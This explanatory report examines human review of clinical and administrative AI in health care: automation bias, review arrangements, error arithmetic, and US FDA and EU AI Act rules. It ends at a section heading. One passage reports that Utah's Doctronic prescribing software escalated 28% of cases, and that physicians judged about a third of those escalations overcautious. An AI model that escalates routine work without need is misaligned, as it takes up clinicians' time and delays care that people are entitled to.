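# Human review of AI in health care: where it catches errors, where it fails, and how safeguards differ for administrative and diagnostic systems

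## What clinical and administrative AI do, and what human review means

Human review of AI in health care means that a clinician, billing coder or other staff member checks an AI system's output, either before it affects a patient or soon afterwards. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use these systems to book appointments, write notes, warn of infection, read scans and process claims. The systems make mistakes, and the usual remedy is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an output before it takes effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of the research by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human-oversight measures for high-risk systems.

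The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in clinicians' work from writing a diagnosis or message from scratch to accepting, rejecting or revising one that software has produced. The agency adds that this model depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

In this report, diagnostic AI means AI whose output bears directly on a patient's diagnosis or treatment, including advice on who needs care first. Administrative AI supports the business and workflow of care, such as scheduling, coding, documentation, messaging and claims. An older term, clinical decision support, covers any software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a care decision. A warning that two drugs interact is a common example.

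### One patient, from booking to claim

Ellen Marsh, an invented patient, is 66 and has weak kidneys and a cough that has lasted three weeks. She calls her clinic, and scheduling software offers her an appointment. Some hospitals already use software to phone patients. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that an AI phone agent at Mount Sinai in New York gives patients instructions before a heart procedure, and that the head of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse at the hospital testified that nurses must still check the agent's work.

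At the appointment, an ambient scribe records the conversation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The scribe usually uses a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to generate text. That evening, Marsh writes to the clinic to ask whether she can take ibuprofen. An LLM drafts the reply and a nurse sends it. Although this task counts as messaging, ibuprofen could damage her kidneys if the reply wrongly says she can take it.

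Two days later she arrives in the emergency department with low blood pressure, and the hospital's system raises an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a real case described in Scientific American, a charge nurse in Nevada ordered rapid intravenous fluids for an elderly woman because of such an alert. Another nurse, Adam Hart, saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused to give it. A doctor stepped in and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The account is Hart's, and the hospital would not comment.

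Marsh has a chest X-ray. Image-reading software marks a patch on one lung, and a radiologist decides whether it matters. The emergency doctor types the findings into an LLM, which lists pneumonia first and heart failure second. After Marsh goes home, software proposes billing codes from her notes and a coder corrects them. Her doctor then orders a follow-up scan that needs prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve it in advance. The insurer's software compares the request with the policy's criteria and recommends whether to cover it.

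These systems use one another's output. If the scribe's draft omits the kidney disease and the doctor signs it anyway, the message draft, the diagnostic list, the billing codes and the coverage recommendation may all start from a faulty record. A later reviewer who checks an output against that record will find that the two agree, and so may miss the omission.

The line between administrative and clinical work is disputed. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's medical licensing board objected that a renewal requires reassessment and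 clinical decision-making, to adjust doses and to watch for side effects and interactions. By the definitions above, the board is right, because a renewal continues a treatment. The law, however, uses its own tests to classify software.

### Automation bias

A reviewer has to correct wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. A wrongful override occurs when the reviewer changes a correct output into a wrong one.

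Automation bias is the main factor that lowers the detection rate. Researchers first described it in aviation (*Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). It leads people to follow wrong outputs (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission).

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software gave no alerts, in others it flagged the dangerous drug, and in the rest it missed that drug and flagged a safe one.

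The students overlooked the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with faulty alerts, so they did worse with faulty alerts than with none. They also left out the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and had included a drug reference in the system for checking. Each faulty scenario combined a false alarm with a missing alert, so the false alarm may have distracted students from the dangerous drug. The 77.8% is therefore an imperfect measure of the effect of a missing alert alone.

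Omission is the harder form to guard against, because clinicians see no prompt to make a decision. *MDEF-AI* (2026) argues that clinicians take a missing alert or a low-risk score as positive evidence of safety, and that the danger grows as they trust the system more. *Deciding with the machine* (2026), a nursing paper, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had flagged nothing. Alert fatigue, by contrast, leads to wrongful overrides. The same paper describes a nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts and now dismisses each new one by reflex.

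### Five ways to arrange the review

"Human oversight" can involve different amounts of checking. In the most familiar arrangement, the AI answers first and a person approves the answer. Billing codes are usually handled this way. Strong and colleagues cite long-term fieldwork in which hospital documentation specialists treated the software's codes as a "rough draft" to validate and correct, and kept full responsibility for the result. The reviewer doesn't have to write an answer from scratch, but sees the software's answer before forming a view.

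The person can instead judge first and then see the AI's answer. In one arm of the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), physicians worked through a case with ordinary resources such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate and wrote down their answers. They then pasted the case and their answers into a custom chatbot, read its second opinion, and decided whether to revise their answers. Physicians in the other arm could use the chatbot from the start. Designs that make a clinician form or record a judgement first are called cognitive forcing. They take longer, but they leave a record of what the clinician thought before the software could influence it.

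AI can also act as a second reader. British breast screening normally has two people read every mammogram. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system alongside routine reading for 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. In one of the designs they simulated, the software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman need not return. A second person read the images when the two disagreed. Under this design, a cancer that both the first reader and the software miss gets no further review.

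Under deferral, the AI handles some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. In a second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, the software must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In the Doctronic pilot, the software escalated 28% of cases, and TechTarget reports that physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overcautious. Unnecessary escalations take up clinicians' time, but it is worse when the software treats a difficult case as easy, because under true deferral no clinician sees it. The Doctronic pilot was not yet true deferral, because physicians were still checking the other 72% of cases.

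Finally, the AI may act alone while people audit samples afterwards. Utah's acne prescription pilot, which the company Nolla Health opened to patients in October 2026, is due to reach this arrangement in stages. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, then reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after the software has sent them. After that, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician spot-checks at least 10% each month. Up to 90% of prescriptions therefore get no human review. Such audits can estimate how often the software errs, but they cannot stop a particular error from reaching a patient. Nolla's chief executive argues that acne creams and gels carry little risk.

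One product can pass through several of these arrangements. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) lays out three phases for Doctronic: approval of every renewal in advance, then review soon after the prescription is issued, then random sampling. Accounts differ on how much review the middle phase involves. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians retrospectively reviewing the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

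### The numbers behind a review

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a commercial system that read mammograms first had a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5%.

At those rates, if 60 of 10,000 women have breast cancer (the 0.6% prevalence that the study used to approximate screening), the software flags 51 of the 60 and misses nine. It also flags about 2,040 of the 9,940 women without cancer. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who have cancer, is therefore 51 out of roughly 2,090, or 2.4%. The study's weighted estimate was 2.7% for AI-first reading and 3.0% when a human read first. If one woman in five had cancer, the same software would have a positive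 predictive value of about 51%.

When 2.4% of flags are correct, a reviewer who dismissed them all would be right about 98 times in 100 but would also dismiss every cancer the software had found.

The override rate is the share of all AI outputs, right or wrong, that reviewers reject or change. Hospitals can calculate it easily, but it is a poor measure of review quality. If ten outputs in 100 are wrong and the reviewer changes ten, the override rate is 10% whether the reviewer corrected all ten errors or changed ten correct outputs instead.

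The live part of the Scottish study shows the difficulty. People took another look whenever the software suggested recalling a woman whom routine reading had cleared. de Vries and colleagues report 1,345 such flags. The reviewers dismissed 1,290 of them, an override rate of 96%, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. The positive predictive value was therefore 20% for the recalls and under 1% for the flags. The high override rate does not prove the software useless, because the flags led reviewers to find 11 cancers that two human readers had missed. How many of the 1,290 dismissals were mistakes is unknown, because three-year follow-up is not yet available.

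In Utah, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's software recommended and wanted more information on the other 9%. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed that 9% and thought the extra information unnecessary in most cases. Many of the first physician's objections may have been wrongful overrides, or the second physician may have been too lenient. Both physicians were reviewing for the company, and the state has since begun an independent review.

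### What researchers have studied

Strong and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 in which people and AI shared a health-care task. Out of 17,463 records, they kept 140 studies. Some studies fall under more than one heading in the table.

| Task | Studies | What researchers mostly measured |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interpretation | 88 | Accuracy, sensitivity, reading time |
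| Treatment decisions and planning | 26 | Usefulness, workload, changed decisions; patient outcomes in four studies |
| Screening and triage | 20 | Speed, prioritisation, use of resources |
| Administrative and documentation work | 11 | Staff views, fit with workflow, time saved |

About 86% of the studies reported a positive result, but that figure is weaker evidence than it appears. A positive result could mean better accuracy, faster work or simply that users liked the tool, and only 86 of the 140 studies compared people working with AI against people working without it. The reviewers did not formally assess bias, and they think their collection probably over-represents positive results.

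Few studies followed patients beyond the decision. The four treatment studies that did so measured outcomes such as asthma attacks, deaths from sepsis and surgical complications. Radiology has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) covers 21 studies, none of which assessed patient outcomes. A more accurate reading helps a patient only if someone acts on it and treatment is available.

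There is also little evidence on how well human reviewers perform. In the scoping review, 57 studies measured trust in AI. Of these, 41 asked users how much they trusted it, and six used a calibration measure, which tests whether people rely on the software when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong.

There is even less evidence on administrative work. In all 11 studies, a person checked and signed off the software's suggestions, but only four studies tested the output against a known correct answer. Strong and colleagues warn that administrative systems can create hidden checking work and lead people to approve output passively, and that results from diagnostic studies are not directly comparable with results from these systems.

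## How a system is classed as administrative or clinical

US and EU law classify health-care software mainly by its intended use, meaning the purpose for which the developer sells it. The class determines whether anyone other than the developer examines the software before hospitals use it, and what the developer must tell the people who check its output.

In the United States, the classification depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and companies need its clearance or approval to sell many of them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. One exclusion covers software for administrative support of a health-care facility, such as billing, claims processing and appointment scheduling. It applies whether or not a person can check the output.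 This exclusion would cover the software that booked Ellen Marsh's appointment and the software that proposed her billing codes.

A separate exclusion covers some clinical decision support, on stricter conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law on this exclusion, but is not binding. It replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and was reissued with a small correction on 29 January. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the corrected text.

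### The four US criteria

Decision support software stays outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
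3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's inputs. The FDA distinguishes a single result from a stream of measurements. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. Similarly, a radiologist's written report is medical information, but the scan is an image.

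Software fails Criterion 3 if it advises patients or their carers, or if it is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgement.

Criterion 4 is the most relevant to human review. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software, for which patients, and what data it needs, and that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or unexpected data.

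In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. It does not analyse images, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the options. The FDA still classes the software as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables behind each recommendation. With better documentation, the software could fall outside device regulation even if its recommendations stayed the same.

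Under Criterion 4, the clinician's check replaces the regulator's. The criterion requires that a clinician be able to review the advice, but the FDA sets no minimum rate at which clinicians must catch errors. It says only that developers may need to run usability tests in some cases.

### Four systems under the criteria

The FDA lists drug-interaction checks among its examples of software that is not a device, provided that the clinician can see the basis for the warning. The agency suggests a direct link to an up-to-date source on the drug. A link may not be enough, because the medical students in the prescribing experiment described earlier also had a drug reference, and faulty alerts still misled them. A reference does little good if clinicians take the absence of an alert as a reason not to consult it.

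**An LLM that suggests one treatment** fails Criterion 3. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the FDA does not explain how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

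None of the examples in the guidance mentions an LLM. Criterion 4 is likely to be the main obstacle for LLMs, because the developer has to describe the data behind the advice and the studies that validated it. The FDA also still oversees software that bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that can't be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. An LLM that cannot show which guideline or trial supports its suggestion would have trouble with both requirements.

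The LLM that listed pneumonia and heart failure for Marsh could be classed either way. The FDA would allow software to propose possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. If the doctor uploaded the X-ray instead of typing in the findings, the software would be analysing an image and fail Criterion 1. Marsh was also in the emergency department with low blood pressure, and software intended for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4. Since the criteria depend on the developer's intention, a doctor who uses an office tool in an emergency may be using it outside the conditions that kept it exempt.

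The FDA classes software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, and raises an alarm as a medical device. Its reasons are that the alarm is a specific diagnostic output and that it supports a time-critical decision.

**An image reader** is also a device, however much time the radiologist has, because software that highlights abnormalities on a scan and assesses their severity fails the first three criteria. But software that drafts a report summary from the radiologist's written findings can benefit from FDA enforcement discretion, even if the summary includes a diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, provided that a professional revises and finalises the text.

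### What the FDA changed in 2026

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency kept many of its existing policies, and the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

The clearest change concerns single recommendations. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, which compares the two versions, describes the FDA as relaxing Criterion 3 to permit them more explicitly. The software still formally fails the criterion, so the developer depends on the FDA's stated intention not to enforce the rules. This enforcement discretion does not cover every case. The FDA gives the example of a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular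 events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The calculator qualifies, but it would not if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

Since 2022, the FDA has also moved its discussion of automation bias from Criterion 3, which concerns the kind of advice given, to Criterion 4, which concerns the clinician's ability to review that advice. The level of automation and the urgency of the decision moved with it. The agency reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information.

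Law firms disagree about what this move means for urgent decisions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that clinicians can now use software in more ways without it being classed as a device. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* maintains that software for time-critical decisions is still a device. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* says urgency is now a factor under Criterion 4 that makes device status more likely. The National Law Review analysis points out a leftover line that still tied urgency to Criterion 3, and raises the possibility that the FDA kept it by mistake.

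Under the 29 January text, as given in the Innolitics transcript, "software functions intended for a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fail Criterion 4 because a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the advice. Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, so AGG's reading of the outcome is correct. JD Supra is right that the FDA removed the discussion of urgency from Criterion 3, but urgent software still fails Criterion 4. In its note on the 29 January correction, the FDA records that it deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making, which was probably the leftover line.

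The FDA sounds less absolute in another passage, where it lists urgency among the things it "considers". It also allows developers to satisfy Criterion 4 by methods other than those it recommends. A company could try to argue that its urgent alert leaves enough time for review, but the FDA's examples would not support the argument, because every one that the FDA describes as time-critical is classed as a device.

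### The European route

In the European Union, developers must follow two sets of rules. Under Rule 11 of one of them, the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above. A drug-interaction check, which the FDA does not regulate, would probably need this assessment in the EU.

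Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a third-party assessment. Most diagnostic AI sold in Europe therefore counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act also lists uses that are high-risk regardless of the product. These include emergency patient triage and assessing people's eligibility for public health-care services, so some software that a hospital or agency regards as administrative is high-risk too.

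The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions that only assist users, improve efficiency, automate tasks or add convenience do not count.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, so it allows most of the five arrangements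 described earlier.

Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not guarantee that they will catch errors. The students in the prescribing experiment did badly with faulty alerts even though the researchers had warned them. A provider could meet the wording of Article 14 with a well-designed screen and a training leaflet, without measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

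These duties do not yet apply. The Omnibus set two new dates because the technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which the law firm Cobalt says include medical devices. The later date therefore applies to most diagnostic AI, and Chen (2026) counts it as a 12-month extension in *Medical Device AI Now Has Until August 2028*. If a system is both a medical device and listed in Annex III, as an emergency triage tool might be, its provider follows the assessment procedure in the device rules.

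The Omnibus also softened a duty that directly affects reviewers. The original Act required providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

Medical technologies remain subject to both the AI Act and the device rules, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026), a trade association's account of the negotiations. Device makers had hoped for a single set of rules. The European Commission may now limit some of the Act's requirements where the device rules protect people equally well. In December 2025 it also proposed a wider change that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Article 14 could therefore apply to diagnostic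 systems in a different form from its current one.

### What US developers must disclose

A reviewer who knows where a model performs badly is more likely to notice its errors. For about two years, some US rules required developers to provide that kind of information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

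From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives sepsis alerts and readmission scores as examples of such tools. The attributes covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, the data it was trained on and how well it performed. Developers also had to apply risk management to their tools.

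ONC has now withdrawn these requirements. Its proposed HTI-5 rule, issued in December 2025, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 and revises seven. But it still ends the source-attribute and risk-management duties for AI, as proposed, when it takes effect on 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers must still support user feedback on evidence-based tools, which apply published clinical evidence instead of a predictive model.

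ONC reasoned in part that developers had reported little engagement from clinical users. That is plausible for a nurse who has no time mid-shift to read about a model's training data, but the argument is weaker for a hospital committee choosing a sepsis alert or deciding how to monitor one. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change shifts the work of vetting AI onto them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6.

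Developers may keep providing the information. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their contracts, because many of the capabilities that certification used to guarantee will now depend on those contracts. Developers that want their decision support to stay outside device regulation have a further reason to provide the information. They have to satisfy Criterion 4, and the FDA's guidance on that criterion recommends providing much of the same information. Administrative software doesn't need such information to qualify for its own exclusion.

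### Where intended use breaks down

Suppose an LLM summarises Marsh's long medical record before she is admitted and leaves out her penicillin allergy. The hospital bought the software to save reading time. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries as examples of non-device software, and a summary that only repeats facts from the record contains no recommendation for anyone to question. Yet a doctor who relies on it may prescribe penicillin for her pneumonia, and she could have a severe reaction within minutes.

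The summary looks complete, so nothing in it prompts the doctor to check. To find the omission, the doctor would have to open the full record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A drug-allergy check might catch the mistake, but only if it reads the allergy list in the record and someone has kept that list up to date.

The FDA classes software that advises patients as a device, while software that advises professionals can be exempt. The software that drafted the reply about ibuprofen falls between the two, because it writes to the patient but a nurse sends the text. If the nurse looks up Marsh's kidney function and corrects the draft, the software has supported a professional. But the patient has received medical advice from software if she sends it unread, even though the developer describes the product the same way in both cases.

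Software that recommends whether to cover Marsh's follow-up scan also counts as administrative, because it checks a request against a policy. But a wrong refusal could delay a lung cancer diagnosis, and some US states already restrict the use of AI to deny coverage.

A system's label can also make it seem more dangerous than it is. If software diagnoses a sinus infection from the sound of a cough, the FDA classes it as a device because it analyses a signal. But most people with a wrongly diagnosed sinus infection come to little harm.

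Products that do several jobs are harder to classify. The FDA accepts that one product can contain both device and non-device functions, and has a separate policy for assessing such products. Hospitals need to make the same distinction. An ambient scribe that starts to suggest diagnoses has gained a clinical function, even if its name and contract have not changed.

### A test by consequence

A hospital can ask what would happen if an output were wrong and nobody noticed. The order of the four questions below is this reference's own, and no regulator has adopted them as a set.

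1. How severe is the worst harm that the error could plausibly cause?
2. Can anyone reverse that harm?
3. How soon would it occur?
4. Does the reviewer have the information needed to see the error?

Classification starts with how much harm an error could do, because a trivial error needs little checking however fast it spreads. If the harm could be serious, the hospital considers whether it could be reversed and how soon it would occur, to judge whether a later correction would still help. If it would not, the hospital should treat the system as clinical, whatever the developer calls it, and have someone check the output before it takes effect. That check can work only if the reviewer has enough information to find errors. A reviewer who sees only a fluent summary cannot tell that an allergy has been left out, so the hospital would have to supply the missing information or find a safeguard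 other than approval.

The table applies the questions to errors in the systems that Marsh encountered. The entries are judgements about plausible cases, not measurements.

| Error | Usual US class | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | How soon? | Can the reviewer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler books a routine visit in the wrong clinic | Administrative | Inconvenience, short delay | Yes | Days | Yes, from the booking |
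| Software proposes the wrong billing code | Administrative | Wrong bill | Yes | Weeks | Yes, with the clinical note |
| Insurer's software recommends refusing a scan | Administrative | Late cancer diagnosis | An appeal can reverse the refusal but not the delay | Weeks or months | Only with the full record |
| Message draft approves ibuprofen | Depends on the product | Kidney damage | Not always | Days | Only with the kidney history |
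| Summary omits an allergy | Usually not a device | Death | No | Minutes after the drug | Not from the summary |
| Interaction check misses a dangerous drug | Not a device | Death | No | Hours or days | Only by looking up the drugs |
| Sepsis alert fails to sound | Device | Death | No | Hours | From the patient's condition, if someone looks |
| Image reader misses a cancer | Device | Death | Not always | Months or years | Yes, from the image |

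By this test, some systems in the most heavily regulated legal classes have reviewers who are well placed to see an error. A radiologist has the whole image but may still miss the cancer. A doctor who reads an AI summary may have much less to go on, and the software can be used without an outside body having examined it.

European and US regulators between them already ask all four questions. Under Europe's Rule 11, severity and irreversibility determine the device class. Under Criterion 4, the FDA considers urgency and the information the reviewer has. Regulators mostly ask these questions only about software already classed as clinical, but a hospital can also ask them about administrative software.

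Utah describes prescription renewals as administrative work, but that description is little guide to the harm a wrong renewal could cause. In defending lighter review for acne prescriptions, Nolla considers the harm from errors. The company stands to benefit from lighter review, but a pharmacist can check its conclusion drug by drug.

The test doesn't measure how often errors occur, so a hospital also needs an estimate of the error rate before it decides how many reviewers to assign. Its result also depends on how far ahead one looks. A scheduling mistake could delay a cancer diagnosis, and a wrong billing code could mislead a later doctor who takes it for a confirmed disease. If every remote possibility counts, every system becomes clinical. A workable limit is to count only the harm that could happen before someone with independent information is next due to look at the case. For a routine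 appointment, that person may be the receptionist who phones the day before to confirm it. For the summary that omits the allergy, nobody may be due to check the case between the prescription and the first dose.

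## How error detection depends on time, workload and alert volume

After a person has reviewed an AI system's outputs, two kinds of error remain: wrong outputs that the reviewer missed, and correct outputs that the reviewer made wrong. Let e be the software's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and w the rate of wrongful override. The reviewer leaves a share 1 − d of the wrong outputs uncorrected and spoils a share w of the correct ones. Adding the two gives:

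errors after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review lowers it only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, that is, if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·w.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and introduces errors into 3% of correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs from a weaker and a stronger system.

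| Per 1,000 outputs | Software wrong 10% of the time | Software wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong | 27 | 29 |
| Errors after review | 67 (6.7%) | 37 (3.7%) |

The same reviewer cuts the weaker system's errors by a third but nearly doubles the stronger system's errors. Below an error rate of w/(d + w), about 4.8% here, review adds more errors than it removes. As software improves, a reviewer who once reduced errors can therefore begin to increase them without working any differently.

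An error count gives every error equal weight. With the stronger system, the reviewer corrects 12 errors and introduces about 29, so review still does more good than harm if the corrected errors are on average at least two and a half times as serious as the introduced ones. That is plausible for drug-interaction checks, because a missed interaction can kill a patient, while an unnecessary change may only result in a less convenient drug. For billing codes, the count is a fair guide because both kinds of error usually lead to a wrong bill.

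### When errors become rare

The table assumes that the reviewer catches 60% of errors however rare they are, which may be too optimistic. AHRQ warns of a vigilance decrement, in which clinicians who work with a highly reliable system become less watchful and miss the few errors it makes. If the reviewer caught only 30% of the stronger system's errors, the error rate after review would rise from 3.7% to 4.3%.

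A reviewer who has stopped looking closely would probably also make fewer needless changes. If the reviewer caught 30% of errors and wrongly overrode 0.5% of correct outputs, review would lower the error rate from 2% to about 1.9%, a net reduction of about one error per 1,000 outputs read.

AHRQ draws on general research into automation and gives no figure for clinical AI. Most experiments that plant wrong advice can't be used to estimate one because they plant too much of it. In a mammography study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 images. A radiologist who sees an error in nearly every third image has more reason to stay alert than one who sees an error in every fiftieth. Measuring detection at realistic error rates takes a lot of work. To observe 50 errors from a system that is wrong 2% of the time, researchers need about 2,500 reviewed outputs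 and must establish the right answer for each.

Without such measurements, some researchers use models. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation, with no observations of nurses, to estimate how accurate an AI system must be before nurses can use it safely. The simulation multiplies the software's error rate by the user's reliance on it. It assumes that reliance rises with the software's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the user's experience. For a novice doing a complex task with software that is right 70% of the time, the simulation gives a reliance of about 88% and therefore an error rate of about 26% (88% of the 30% of outputs that are wrong). To keep errors below 10%, the software would have to be right at least 89% of the time.

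Hospitals should not treat 89% as a safety standard, because Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says they still need testing with nurses. Tajima fitted part of the reliance equation to experiments in which members of the public, recruited online, used software to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima took the effects of experience and task difficulty from theory and earlier literature.

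The simulation also covers only half of the formula above. It counts the wrong outputs that people follow, e(1 − d), but not the correct outputs that they reject. It uses people's overall rate of agreement with the software as the chance that they follow a wrong output, although people often agree with a correct output because they reached the same answer themselves. It has no term for time pressure or workload.

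### What a reviewer needs

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on the reviewer's job, the information available and the time allowed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. Causal power is the ability to change the system's output or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

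These conditions imply five practical needs for someone who checks AI outputs in a hospital. The list of needs and the examples from Ellen Marsh's care are original to this report.

| Need | Related condition | How review fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Self-control and epistemic access | The nurse could look up Marsh's kidney function but has 40 other messages waiting |
| Independent information | Epistemic access | The doctor sees only an AI summary that omits her allergy |
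| Skill | Epistemic access | A new nurse reads the kidney result but does not know that ibuprofen is a risk |
| Authority | Causal power | A coder notices a wrong code but cannot change it |
| A reason to look | Self-control and fitting intentions | The last 200 drafts were fine, so the nurse sends the next one unread |

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, had all five by his own account, but a doctor still had to order a different treatment.

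Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only appear to give a person influence. Their examples include a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. A hospital creates something similar if it lets staff report AI errors but assigns nobody to read the reports.

The conditions come from a conceptual analysis, and no experiment has tested them as a set. They are useful because having more of one usually can't make up for lacking another. For example, extra time will not help a doctor who has only the summary, and a coder who cannot change the code will not benefit from training. Sterz and colleagues also consider work so uneventful that an ordinary person can't keep their mind from wandering, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles. They treat this as a loss of self-control caused by the job, so a hospital that assigns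 such work cannot blame the lapse on the employee's carelessness.

### The time budget

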